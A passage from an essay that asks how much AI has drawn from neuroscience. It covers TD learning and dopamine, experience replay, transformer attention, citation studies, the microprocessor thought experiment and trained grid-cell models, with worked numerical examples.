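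AI researchers may still have more to learn from the visual system. Lindsay reports that convolutional networks usually lose accuracy faster than people do as images become noisier or blurrier, and that training on one kind of noise doesn't protect a network against another. Gershman notes that models based on Hubel and Wiesel's account explain surprisingly little of the activity in the visual cortex.

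### Learning from reward

A dog that hears a bell before each meal learns to salivate at the bell. If a light then regularly comes on before the bell, the dog may start to salivate at the light, even though the light has never been paired with food. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, and it is a problem for any theory in which animals learn only from the reward itself.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, one of the main methods of reinforcement learning, explains the effect by letting a learner use changes in its own predictions. The learner keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of the reward it can expect from each situation *s*. When it moves from *s* to a new situation *s′* and receives a reward *r*, it calculates a prediction error:

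*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then adds *α* × *δ* to *V*(*s*), where *α* sets how fast it learns.

Suppose a bell rings, a short pause follows, and then food worth 1 arrives. Set *γ* and *α* to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, and start every estimate at 0. The dog can't tell when the bell will ring, so the value of the time before it stays at 0. The errors on successive trials are as follows:

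| Trial | When the bell rings | When the pause begins | When food is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (no food) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the food is a surprise, so the value of the pause rises to 1. On the second trial the pause predicts food, so the value of the bell rises to 1. By the third trial only the bell is surprising. If the food then does not arrive, the error is negative. With a smaller *α*, the error still moves from the food to the bell, but over many more trials.

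Hassabis and colleagues call the development of TD methods "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning. This is plausible because Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who did most to develop the theory, also worked on conditioning. They published a model of it in 1981, and in 1983, with Charles Anderson, they described "neuronlike adaptive elements" that could solve control problems. Sutton set out the general TD method in 1988, and in 1990 he and Barto used it in a new account of conditioning.

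Gershman considers the animal data less influential than this sequence suggests. Sutton and Barto's 1981 and 1990 accounts of conditioning rested on largely the same experiments, but only the later one used TD learning. If the experiments had been a powerful source of ideas, he argues, they should have found the algorithm by 1981. Between the two accounts, Sutton and Barto clarified the structure of the engineering problem, and this improved their model of animals.

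The argument shows that the experiments weren't enough, but they could still have mattered. People often need years to solve a problem they would never have taken up without a particular observation. Conditioning gave Sutton and Barto a reason to think about prediction over time and known results to check their equations against. Gershman also says that they followed neuroscience and considered whether their learning rules were biologically plausible. Their early project at the University of Massachusetts explored Harry Klopf's theory that individual neurons seek excitation much as animals seek pleasure.

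A stronger reason to doubt that AI needed research on animal learning is that an engineer had already used a similar idea. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a program that learned to play checkers by adjusting its score for a position towards the scores of later positions. Samuel wanted a program that improved with practice, and he didn't base the method on animal learning. His program lacked the general theory that made TD learning so useful, but it suggests that work on games alone might eventually have led engineers to TD learning.

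### Dopamine and the prediction error

The best-known biological evidence came after the algorithm. Wolfram Schultz had recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect juice. At first the neurons responded to the juice. Once a cue reliably came before it, they responded to the cue instead, and when the juice failed to arrive, their firing fell below its normal rate. *A neural substrate of prediction and reward*, by Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997), interpreted these responses as the prediction error of TD learning. The pattern is essentially the one in the table.

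This is an unusually good example of convergence. The algorithm made a specific and somewhat odd prediction, that the signal should move from the reward to the cue, and recordings showed the same shift in neurons. But TD learning had already produced a backgammon program that played at expert level, so engineers didn't need the recordings to know that the method was worth pursuing.

The recordings also leave open the harder problem of credit assignment. A TD error is a single number, shared across the whole system, that reflects whether things went better or worse than expected. If a billion connections all receive a signal of −1, the signal doesn't show which of them were responsible. In *The brain as a blueprint*, a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, Etter (2025) similarly thinks that global signals like dopamine are probably not the main drivers of credit assignment, though they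 might work together with local signals that inhibitory neurons help to compute.

The next major development again began in AI. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind described distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how likely each possible reward is. An ordinary TD learner learns only the average. Their method improved scores on Atari video games.

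A system can learn a distribution of rewards by combining many learners that differ in how strongly they respond to rewards above and below their predictions. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A learner that responds equally to both kinds of error settles on a prediction of 5. One that responds three times as strongly when the reward is higher than predicted settles on 7.5, the prediction *V* at which 3 × (10 − *V*) = *V*. A learner with the opposite bias settles on 2.5. Together, the predictions carry information about the spread of rewards that the average alone does not.

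In 2020 Dabney and colleagues, including neuroscientists at Harvard, reported signs of this in mice. They gave the animals rewards of varying size and measured each dopamine neuron's reversal point, the reward size at which it fired at its normal rate. The reversal point differed from neuron to neuron, and neurons with a high one tended to respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory predicts. If the neurons had differed only through random noise, there would be no obvious reason for the two measurements to be related. The paper's abstract describes the proposal as "inspired by recent artificial intelligence research", so the idea appeared in AI first.

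Some neuroscientists now question the whole prediction-error account. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues gave mice sugar water at random times without any cue. Under the prediction-error account, the dopamine response to each drop shouldn't grow as the mice get used to the situation, but it did. The researchers proposed that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth working out, and that the animal then searches its memory for what came before. In 2023 Luke Coddington and colleagues argued that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns from its actions and doesn't supply the error itself.

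Lechen Qian and colleagues, including Gershman, defended the TD account in 2025, arguing that TD learning can explain data of this kind if the model has a realistic description of the situations the animal distinguishes. The table above treats the pause as a separate situation, but we chose that for the example, and other choices lead to different errors. This flexibility helps reconcile the theory with awkward results, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

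Little in AI depends on this dispute, because TD algorithms would work as well as before even if researchers showed that dopamine doesn't carry a TD error. But if animals use some other rule that learns from fewer experiences, a precise description of it would give engineers new and useful guidance about the learning rule.

TD learning drew on animal psychology but very little on recordings from neurons, so it counts as coming from neuroscience only if neuroscience includes psychology. It specifies part of a learning rule exactly, though Sutton and Barto had to derive the formula themselves. It is relevant to more of a general system than convolution is, because any agent that pursues long-term goals has to learn from delayed results. Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, although one popular method, group relative policy optimisation, does not use the learned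 value estimates that TD learning depends on.

### Experience replay

An agent wastes information if it learns from each experience once and then forgets it. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin, then at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed *experience replay* as a remedy. The agent stores what it saw, what it did, what reward it got and what it saw next, then learns from these records again. Lin's reasons were practical. Some experiences are rare, and others, such as a robot damaging itself, are expensive to repeat.

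He also found that replaying a sequence backwards helps. In the dog example, the value of the food took two trials to reach the bell when learning ran forwards. A learner that stored the first trial and replayed it in reverse would raise the value of the pause to 1 and then, in the same pass, the value of the bell to 1.

Neuroscientists were developing a similar idea around the same time. David Marr had suggested in 1971 that the hippocampus stores the day's events and later passes them to the neocortex. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that hippocampal cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. A year later James McClelland, McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published their theory that the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex learns slowly. In 2006 David Foster and Wilson found that rats resting after a run replay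 the route in reverse, 14 years after Lin had recommended reverse replay for robots.

The method became famous through the deep Q-network, or DQN, which DeepMind trained to play Atari games from pixels. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order can overfit to the most recent ones. DQN stored the last million steps and trained on small random samples of them. When DeepMind's researchers removed replay, the score on the game Breakout fell from about 317 to about 10.

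In their 2013 paper on DQN, Volodymyr Mnih and his colleagues credited Lin and defended replay on engineering grounds. In their 2015 *Nature* paper, they called replay "biologically inspired" and discussed the hippocampus. Two years later, Hassabis and colleagues went further and wrote that replay was "directly inspired" by theories of how the brain's memory systems interact. They compared DQN's store of experiences to "a very primitive hippocampus".

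This doesn't fit the dates well as an account of where the technique came from, because Lin described it before the 1994 recordings and the 1995 theory. It may better explain why DeepMind chose it. Demis Hassabis had studied the hippocampus for his doctorate, and someone who knows that brains replay experience has an extra reason to try the technique. That would be modest guidance, helping a laboratory choose among existing methods, but the 2013 paper doesn't mention any such influence.

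The resemblance is also loose. DQN stores exact copies of its experiences and picks from them at random, whereas the hippocampus replays ordered sequences at high speed. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues described an improvement to DQN that ranks experiences by the size of the prediction error. A move that unexpectedly loses the game would rank high, and a large reward that the system fully predicted would rank low. Hassabis and colleagues cite this method as a closer match to the hippocampus, but they incorrectly describe it as giving priority to highly rewarding events, as hippocampal replay seems to.

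A related technique has a better claim to have come from theoretical neuroscience. In 2007 Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan analysed when an animal should act on memories of single episodes. They concluded that this works best when the animal has little experience of its surroundings, because gradual learning hasn't yet had time to work. In 2016 Charles Blundell and his colleagues at DeepMind built an agent on this principle, called *episodic control*. For each possible action, the agent lists the situations in which it took that action and the best total reward that followed each one. In a new situation, it finds the most similar entries for each action, averages their rewards and takes the action with the highest average. If the three closest memories of jumping led to rewards of 4, 5 and 9 (an average of 6), and the three closest memories of waiting led to 2, 3 and 4 (an average of 3), the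 agent jumps.

According to Hassabis and colleagues, agents using episodic control at first learned strikingly faster than deep reinforcement learning, as the 2007 analysis had predicted. The theory came before the agents and predicted when the method should help. It also gave engineers a method for action selection, a part of the design specification that neuroscience rarely addresses. The engineers still had to decide how to measure similarity and how many memories to compare. Because the advantage is greatest early in learning, episodic control is more a supplement to a slower learner than a design for a general one.

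Experience replay itself fails the question about timing, because engineers had it working before anyone could have copied it from the 1994 recordings. It also settles only part of one item, the order in which a system goes through its training experience. Episodic control passes on origin and design, and perhaps on timing, but not on generality.

### Attention and the transformer

The word *attention* suggests that AI took the idea from psychology. People and other primates attend to one place or object after another instead of processing everything in view equally, and neuroscientists have built detailed models of how this helps. Some AI researchers borrowed the idea openly. In 2014 a DeepMind team built a network that processes an image as a series of small glimpses and selects where the next one should be. Hassabis and colleagues write that the network could ignore irrelevant objects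 in a cluttered scene and avoided the computation needed to process the whole image at once.

The transformer's attention has a different history, which Keith Murray traces to a problem in machine translation in *The promise of NeuroAI*, an essay critical of NeuroAI. The translation networks of the time read a sentence word by word, compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and wrote the translation from that list. The list couldn't hold all of a long sentence. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network look back at the original words as it wrote each new one, and give more weight to the relevant ones. In 2017 a team at Google removed the word-by-word reading and built a network mostly out of attention, which they called the transformer.

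Murray writes that the 2014 researchers took nothing from neuroscientists who had published an attention-like model of vision 16 years earlier. Bahdanau's recollection supports this. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made public in 2024, Bahdanau said the idea came from translation exercises at school, where his eyes had moved back and forth between the text and his translation. The idea was therefore modeled on human behavior, but it came from his observation of himself rather than from research on the brain. He had called the model RNNSearch, and Bengio added the word "attention" late in the writing.

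Other writers give neuroscience more credit. Hassabis and colleagues say that attention to the contents of memory, a recent focus of neuroscience, also inspired work in AI, and they cite the 2014 translation paper as one result. Etter's list of biological features that deep learning has implemented includes architectures that support attention. Both accounts are reviews written after the method had succeeded, so the inventor's recollection deserves more weight, as it did with dropout.

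The operation at the centre of the transformer is short:

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*

For each word in a text, the network computes three lists of *d* numbers from its current representation of that word. The *query* represents the kind of information to look for in other words, the *key* represents the kind of information the word offers, and the *value* is the information it can pass on. *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of these lists, with one row for each word. (This *V* is unrelated to the *V* of TD learning.) Multiplying *Q* by *K*ᵀ gives a score for how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. The softmax function turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these to take a weighted average of the values.

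For example, suppose *d* is 4 and the network is processing the word "it", weighing only "dog" and "cat". If "it" scores 4 with "dog" and 2 with "cat", dividing by √4 gives 2 and 1. The softmax weights are then *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹) ≈ 0.73 for "dog" and 0.27 for "cat". The network updates its description of "it" with a mixture of the two words in those proportions.

Buonomano, in The Transmitter, gives two reasons why transformer attention isn't attention in the neuroscientist's sense and would be hard for neurons to do. Attention in the brain selects some information and suppresses the rest, according to the animal's expectations and goals, whereas a transformer rates the relationship between all pairs of words. Biological attention also reduces the amount of processing needed, while the transformer's operation requires a great deal of it, since a thousand words make a million pairs.

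Buonomano's other reason is that the multiplication in attention is "at best, an awkward mathematical operation to implement with neurons". In most artificial networks, a layer multiplies its current activity by weights that it learned earlier, much as a neuron's inputs pass through synapses of a certain strength. In attention, the network multiplies queries by keys, both just computed from the present text. To do this, a neuron would need a synapse whose strength was another neuron's momentary activity. Transformers also lack working memory in the usual sense. When a chatbot writes a sentence, it adds each new word to its input and continues from the longer text.

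Murray thinks engineers favoured recurrent networks for language partly because the brain is recurrent, and recurrence turned out to hold them back. If so, guidance from neuroscience was harmful here. But engineers had another good reason to use recurrent networks, since words arrive one at a time. Murray doesn't show which reason mattered more, and his example depends on how much the brain's recurrence influenced their choice.

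Of the four cases, attention is the most relevant to general systems, since nearly all of today's leading AI models depend on it. It also drew the least from neuroscience. The idea came from a translation problem and the formula from engineering experiments, and there is no sign that brain research sped up its development.

The links with the brain came afterwards, and some are mathematical results. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield had described a network of simple neurons that stores memories in its connections. Given a fragment of a memory, the network settles into the whole. A Hopfield network of 1,000 neurons can reliably store only about 140 random patterns. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and his colleagues studied a modern version with a far larger capacity. If the columns of *X* are the stored patterns and *q* is the fragment, the network retrieves a memory by computing *X* softmax(*βX*ᵀ*q*),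 where *β* controls how sharply the network favours the closest match. With *β* = 1/√*d*, this is the attention operation for a single query, with the stored patterns serving as both keys and values.

The proof is sound, but it relates attention to a network that theorists had redesigned for greater capacity, not to Hopfield's original network. Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield showed how to build such networks from ordinary connections between pairs of neurons by adding a layer with one hidden neuron for each memory. In a transformer, however, the "memories" are the words of the text it is processing. A brain that worked this way would have to store those words in its synapses within moments.

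In 2021 James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Tim Behrens modified a transformer and showed that the result was closely related to an existing theory of how the hippocampus maps space. An ordinary transformer labels each word with its position in the text. They replaced these labels with ones that the network learned to update from its own movements. Some of its units came to resemble the cells that animals use to keep track of where they are. The match is a useful clue for neuroscientists, though it depended on changing how the transformer handles position.

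Others have proposed that astrocytes (supporting brain cells) or short-term changes in synapses could perform something like attention. Murray considers these proposals promising but was surprised to find no conclusive evidence that a brain carries out the operation in any of these ways.

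## What citation studies and institutions show about the exchange

People remember convolutional networks and the dopamine signal partly because such cases are rare, so these examples can't show how much AI researchers draw on neuroscience in general. Citation studies cover thousands of papers. Analysts treat each reference as evidence of influence, so when an AI paper cites a paper on the hippocampus, they count the citation as an influence of neuroscience on AI.

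In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra reports an analysis of citations between the two fields. He finds that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts.

A tool, such as a program that tracks a mouse's paws on video, can speed up research without changing anyone's theory of the brain. The classical concept that learning changes the strength of connections shaped AI, but a builder who already knows it gains nothing from another citation to it. Duarte writes that the recent achievements of AI owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles". Like Monaco and colleagues, he concedes this while arguing for closer ties, since he still regards the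 brain as the only known intelligence that is fully general.

Recent neuroscience may have produced little that engineers can use, or engineers may not know about it. Either could explain why AI papers cite mostly classical concepts. Age also plays a part, because a paper from 1959 has had decades to become the standard reference. A comparison with another field, such as statistics, would help. If AI papers also cite mostly old work in statistics, the pattern is weak evidence about neuroscience in particular.

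### More papers and a smaller share

The Transmitter published two commentaries on Duarte's analysis. One is apparently by Kim Stachenfeld, who has worked at DeepMind. According to the summary on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page, it argues that the rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers amounts to a substantial presence in AI research.

The word "absolute" matters because AI researchers now publish far more papers of every kind. The number of papers that draw on neuroscience can rise while their share falls, if the total grows faster. Suppose that 500 of 5,000 AI papers draw on neuroscience in one year, and 2,000 of 50,000 do ten years later. The number has quadrupled, but the share has dropped from 10% to 4%.

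Similarly, American output of English-language articles that combine AI and neuroscience has grown, but more slowly than China's or India's. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, the American count grew by 57% between 2019 and 2024, while China's grew by 144% and India's by 254%.

Christiano's claim that neuroscience matters less and less relative to everything else in AI is about the share. The number is more relevant to whether brain research still gives engineers ideas. Neither figure can test the strong form of the claim, since one decisive paper would refute it but 2,000 papers loosely inspired by neuroscience would not.

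The same commentary points out that many design choices in current AI tools resemble properties that neuroscientists attribute to the brain. But a resemblance isn't evidence that a design choice came from neuroscience, as the transformer's attention mechanism shows.

### Mapping AI inside neuroscience

The largest published studies on the subject measure AI's influence on neuroscience rather than the reverse. In *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025), Sylvain Fontaine, a sociologist of science in Paris, examined where AI has spread within brain research. Fontaine collected 855,691 papers from 421 neuroscience journals, published between 1970 and 2020. Of these, 26,374, or about 3%, had a term from AI in the title or abstract.

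To map the field, he used a language model that turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for papers on similar subjects. A second program converted the lists into points on a plane, and a third found nine dense regions, which he treated as subfields. He then measured how central AI topics were to each subfield, using networks in which two topics are linked if they label the same paper. The procedure starts with a threshold of, for example, ten links and repeatedly removes topics with fewer links than that, until every remaining topic has at least ten links to other remaining topics. It then repeats this with higher thresholds. If a topic remains up to a threshold of 30, and the last topics in the network remain up to 40, it scores 30/40, or 0.75.

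Fontaine found that AI and neuroscience have kept growing together, but that since the 1990s the growth has favoured research on neurodegenerative diseases. Citations between papers showed that AI methods developed in one subfield mostly stayed there. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2024), an earlier study by Fontaine and colleagues, also followed citations to papers outside neuroscience journals and found that a dedicated group of researchers did most of the work on AI.

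None of this measures what AI took from the brain. A program that detects early Alzheimer's disease in scans counts as AI in neuroscience, but it offers no guidance to someone designing a general system. The 2025 study's data also end in 2020 and leave out conference proceedings, where AI researchers publish much of their work. The studies do suggest that ideas seldom spread between fields unless people bring them. If methods rarely spread from one part of neuroscience to another, findings about the brain are unlikely to reach AI laboratories without such people.

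### What citations miss

Some influence leaves no citation, as when Le Cun and colleagues did not cite Hubel and Wiesel. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term *obliteration by incorporation* for cases where an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. An analyst can try to find these uncited influences by following chains of references, but the chains soon include too many papers to be informative. If every paper cites 30 others and none overlap, the third step reaches 27,000 papers, and nearly any AI paper would be linked to some work by a neuroscientist.

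Other citations record influence that may never have happened. DeepMind's 2015 paper cites neuroscience for experience replay, but its 2013 paper does not. Counting references cannot show whether the later citation acknowledges a real influence or was added to make an engineering choice more interesting to readers of *Nature*.

Even an honest citation may have little to do with designing AI. The Picower Institute, a neuroscience center at MIT, examined the 25 of its papers that AI-related papers cite most. The most cited paper came from Mriganka Sur's research on how experience rewires the brain. Others covered Matthew Wilson's studies of how the hippocampus replays movement through a maze, Earl Miller's work on working memory and selective attention, and Emery Brown's statistical methods for finding patterns in neural activity.

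Wilson concludes that many of the big ideas in AI "were really derived from the biology". The list is weaker support for this than it looks. Experience replay is older than Wilson's recordings of sleeping rats, so later citations to Wilson can't show where the technique came from. Brown's methods help analyse recordings, but an engineer who borrows them gets a statistical tool from a neuroscience laboratory rather than a fact about how brains work.

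### Following the people

The second commentary on Duarte's analysis argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence. It suggests tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields, although its summary describes this approach as less quantitative.

The Transmitter's *Tracing neuroscience's family tree to track its growth* uses Neurotree, a database of who trained whom. Each person with a doctorate gets a "fingerprint" of connections to different academic fields. The average weight of mathematics and physics in these fingerprints has grown since the 1970–1985 period. This again shows other fields influencing neuroscience, but researchers could use the same method to look for neuroscientists among the teachers of people who design leading AI systems.

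Some leaders of AI companies trained in neuroscience and can use what they learned without citing a paper. Demis Hassabis studied the hippocampus before he co-founded DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote his doctoral thesis on the collective behaviour of neural circuits. In 2024, a panel at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, discussed the relationship between the fields. In Brain Inspired's *BI 187*, Tony Zador tells the audience that he has been interested in the intersection of neuroscience and AI since graduate school.

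But someone who leaves neuroscience for AI also brings skill with mathematics, programming and messy data. DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all came to rely on transformers. If training in neuroscience had fixed important design choices, we might expect laboratories run by former neuroscientists to have built noticeably different systems. The training of these laboratories' founders may have influenced which problems they took up and how confident they were that neural networks would work, but it doesn't seem to have given them a different architecture.

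### Who gains from claiming a link

Neuroscientists and AI researchers both have reasons to overstate the connection between their fields. A neuroscientist applying for a grant can make a study of mouse memory sound more urgent by saying it may improve AI. An engineer can make a small change to a network sound more profound by comparing it to the cortex.

At a workshop held by the US National Academies, Ankit Patel, who works on both neuroscience and deep learning, proposed that experiments claiming to advance AI should have to meet a higher bar for funding. An advantage of this proposal is that it would leave most neuroscience alone, including work like Hubel and Wiesel's on how cats see. It would affect an applicant who says that recordings from the prefrontal cortex will lead to better planning in machines. Reviewers could ask which design choice the result would settle, what engineers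 do now instead, and how anyone would measure the difference. But applicants can seldom answer such questions before they have the data, so a strict bar might reward those who propose to confirm what engineers already use.

Journals can also encourage researchers to claim a connection between neuroscience and AI. The NeuroAI section of *Frontiers in Neuroscience* rejects ordinary machine learning on neural data that yields no insight into the brain, as well as AI methods with no basis in brain function or implications for it. According to the section's page, papers should ideally make a clear and substantive contribution to both disciplines. This is a sensible way to keep out work that is NeuroAI only in name, but it also gives researchers whose result matters to one field a reason to find something to say about the other.

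Successes are also easier to find than failures. Bavaresco (2026), in *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?*, points out that people hear about the brain-inspired methods that led to a published paper or a profitable product. If 100 teams each try an idea from the brain and only the five that succeed publish, a reader sees five successes and no failures. To judge whether the brain was a good source, the reader would also need to count the other 95 teams and know how often ideas from elsewhere work. If engineers with no interest in neuroscience also succeed in one attempt out of 20, looking at the brain gave the 100 teams no advantage.

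Anna Bavaresco raises a second problem, which applies even to methods that succeeded. Training a simple model takes long hours of debugging and adjusting settings, and these details affect the results so much that it is usually very hard to tell whether a method such as dropout worked because of the idea from the brain or because of how it was implemented. When a paper on such a method cites neuroscience, the citation credits the idea but not the implementation, which was most of the work.

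### Missing training or missing ideas?

NeuroAI researchers reply that the exchange is weak because few people and institutions are equipped to carry it out, and that neuroscience has more to offer than AI researchers currently use. Duarte responds to his own results by looking for ways to strengthen the exchange. The 2023 NeuroAI white paper called for a new generation of researchers equally comfortable in engineering and neuroscience, and the NSF workshop's participants complained about how companies spend their money. An essay in The Transmitter describes NeuroAI as almost unheard of until about five years earlier, so its institutions have had little time to produce anything.

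Many of the scientists in a survey summarised on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page said that neuroscientists will need more training in computation, data science and statistics, balanced with a traditional grounding in scientific method. In The Transmitter's *Rethinking neuroscience graduate education in the age of AI* (November 2026), six neuroscientists discussed what graduate programmes should keep, drop and add. But courses that teach neuroscientists to use AI mainly help AI tools spread into neuroscience, as they already do. For findings about the brain to reach AI, engineers would have to learn neuroscience, or neuroscientists would have to work where engineers make design decisions.

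The neuroscientist David Sussillo spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and also held an appointment at Stanford. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), he describes how the two fields diverged and where they might meet again. The article suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still yield insights for AI in the long term. Sussillo has contributed to the first kind of progress himself. At Google he helped develop LFADS, a method that uses a recurrent network to recover the underlying pattern from noisy recordings of neurons. The long-term prediction has no date, so the current record can't count against it.

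DeepMind is the closest thing to a test of whether training and institutions are what's missing. It had Hassabis as a founder, neuroscientists such as Summerfield on its staff, and far more computing power than a university department. If the exchange lacked only people and money, DeepMind should have gained a lot from neuroscience. It did produce episodic control and elastic weight consolidation, which both owe something specific to research on memory and which other laboratories might have been slower to find. But neither became the basis of a general system. DeepMind is only one company, and its managers had commercial reasons to back whatever was already working. Still, its record suggests that better training would bring AI more ideas of this size, and gives little reason to think that the neuroscience literature already contains a general design that a qualified reader could find.

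## Whether findings about parts of the brain add up to a general design

A builder could still try to assemble a design from separate findings, taking the five items of the design specification one at a time.

| Item | What neuroscience has established | What researchers dispute | Could a builder act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Many dopamine neurons respond to unexpected rewards, and sensory areas respond to unexpected inputs | Whether the brain has one objective, many, or none that anyone could write down | Partly, but engineers already use reward and prediction |
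| Learning rule | Synapses change with the activity of the neurons they join, and chemicals such as dopamine influence the change | How the brain assigns credit across many layers | Only by choosing among untested candidates |
| Architecture | The main areas and pathways, and the complete wiring of a fly's brain | Which features matter, and whether the cortex uses one algorithm throughout | In outline |
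| Training experience | Early experience shapes the senses, and animals learn from their own movements | How much innate structure makes up for limited experience | Partly, as a rough order of lessons |
| Action selection | The basal ganglia help to choose actions, and habits are faster than plans | How the brain sets long-term goals and ranks them | For simple choices only |

Even the more useful entries leave out a lot. For training experience, the BabyLM Challenge sets word limits, which The Transmitter compares to what a child hears up to age 13, but these limits don't determine which words to include or in what order.

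Byrnes would say that the learning rule matters far more than most of the other items, and theories such as active inference are meant to cover all five. But most neuroscientists study the items separately, and their answers may not combine, because a learning rule that works in one architecture can fail in another.

The essay *What cognitive science can learn from AI* adds that a system that solves many problems differs from one that solves a single problem. The best way to handle a narrow language task, such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to, is now to start from a general model. If the same is true of brains, researchers could have correct accounts of vision, memory and movement and still not know how to build a system that does all three.

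Researchers also have to get each local account right first, and the main obstacle is that the same data can fit several incompatible theories.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Neuroscientists can't easily check whether their methods reveal how a brain works, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore applied the methods to a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had the full wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and could record each transistor's activity without error.

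First they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two games. Each of these contributes to some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that those games happened to need when they started. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, so a neuroscientist who found a group that only Donkey Kong needed would be wrong to call it the chip's Donkey Kong centre.

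The recordings were misleading in a similar way. Some transistors' activity depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over a region of the chip had rhythms that resembled those in brain recordings. But one analysis, which reduced all the activity to a few underlying patterns, detected the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

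None of the analyses recovered the design. For example, a list of the transistors that each game needs to start doesn't give the rule an adder follows. An adder takes two binary digits and a carry from the previous column, outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. The list also doesn't show how adders and memory cells together carry out an instruction. Anyone who wanted to build another chip would need to know both.

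One objection is that a chip is unlike a brain. Its few kinds of component all run on a clock, and every program uses the same small circuits, so one missing transistor can stop everything. A brain has hundreds of kinds of cell working in parallel, and people lose neurons without losing a skill. Methods developed for brains might therefore work better on brains than on chips. A careful experimenter would also have studied simpler behaviours than whole games, perhaps by comparing a program that only adds with one that only copies.

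These are fair points, and the study doesn't prove that the methods fail on brains. But it shows that they can produce orderly, publishable results without revealing how the system works. The chip was also easier to study in some respects, because it had far fewer parts than even a fly's brain and the data on all of them were perfect.

### Grid cells and the modeller's choices

Researchers can train an artificial network on a task that an animal performs and see whether the network arrives at the animal's solution, instead of analysing recordings. The best-known attempt concerns grid cells, which lie next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires whenever the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice that covers the floor. The cells are grouped into modules whose members share the same lattice spacing and orientation, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the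 next.

Experiments link these cells to *path integration*, keeping track of your position by adding up your own movements. Having several modules might help. Suppose an animal walks along a corridor, and one module has three cells that take turns firing at each step, another has four and a third has five. The combination of active cells repeats only after 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 steps, so 12 cells can distinguish 60 positions, which would take 60 cells if each position had its own. The update is also easy, because every module moves on to its next cell after each step.

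In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, reported in *Nature* that units resembling grid cells emerged in a network trained on path integration. They then built the network into an agent that could take shortcuts through simulated mazes. This suggested that an engineer who chose the right training task might get the brain's solution without copying it.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how often networks trained to track position develop grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, the training settings and the form of the output. They counted a network as having learned the task if its average error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold. Most networks learned to track position,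 but few had any grid-like units.

The result depended mainly on how the modellers encoded position in the network's outputs. Grid-like units appeared when each output was strongest at one place and suppressed in a ring around it. They didn't appear when the outputs were coordinates, or when each output faded smoothly around its peak without the ring. The ringed shape emphasises one wavelength, which the network learned to represent, so the width the modellers chose for the outputs set the spacing of the grid. Nearly all of these networks also produced only one spacing, whereas an animal has several.

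Ben Sorscher and his colleagues, whose models were among those criticized, explain hexagonal grids in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* by path integration together with firing rates that can't fall below zero. Their reply to the criticism, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, disputes the claim that grid cells emerge only under fragile conditions. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that they objected to researchers choosing outputs that would produce grids and then presenting the grids as a natural result of the task, not to fine-tuning. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues also found that grid-like patterns in a network similar to Banino's disappeared when they reduced or removed dropout, although the network still tracked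 position well.

In their review *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) are less critical of the theorists. They don't think sensitivity to settings rules the theory out, since the brain could use the right settings. They are more concerned that the ring of suppression the theory needs doesn't match the hippocampal cells it is supposed to represent. Still, they think the field now largely agrees that grid cells make sense for a system that has to path integrate, encode position precisely and work within biological limits such as low firing rates. This explanation also requires a code that can't be fully read with simple weighted sums, because otherwise a single module would be enough.

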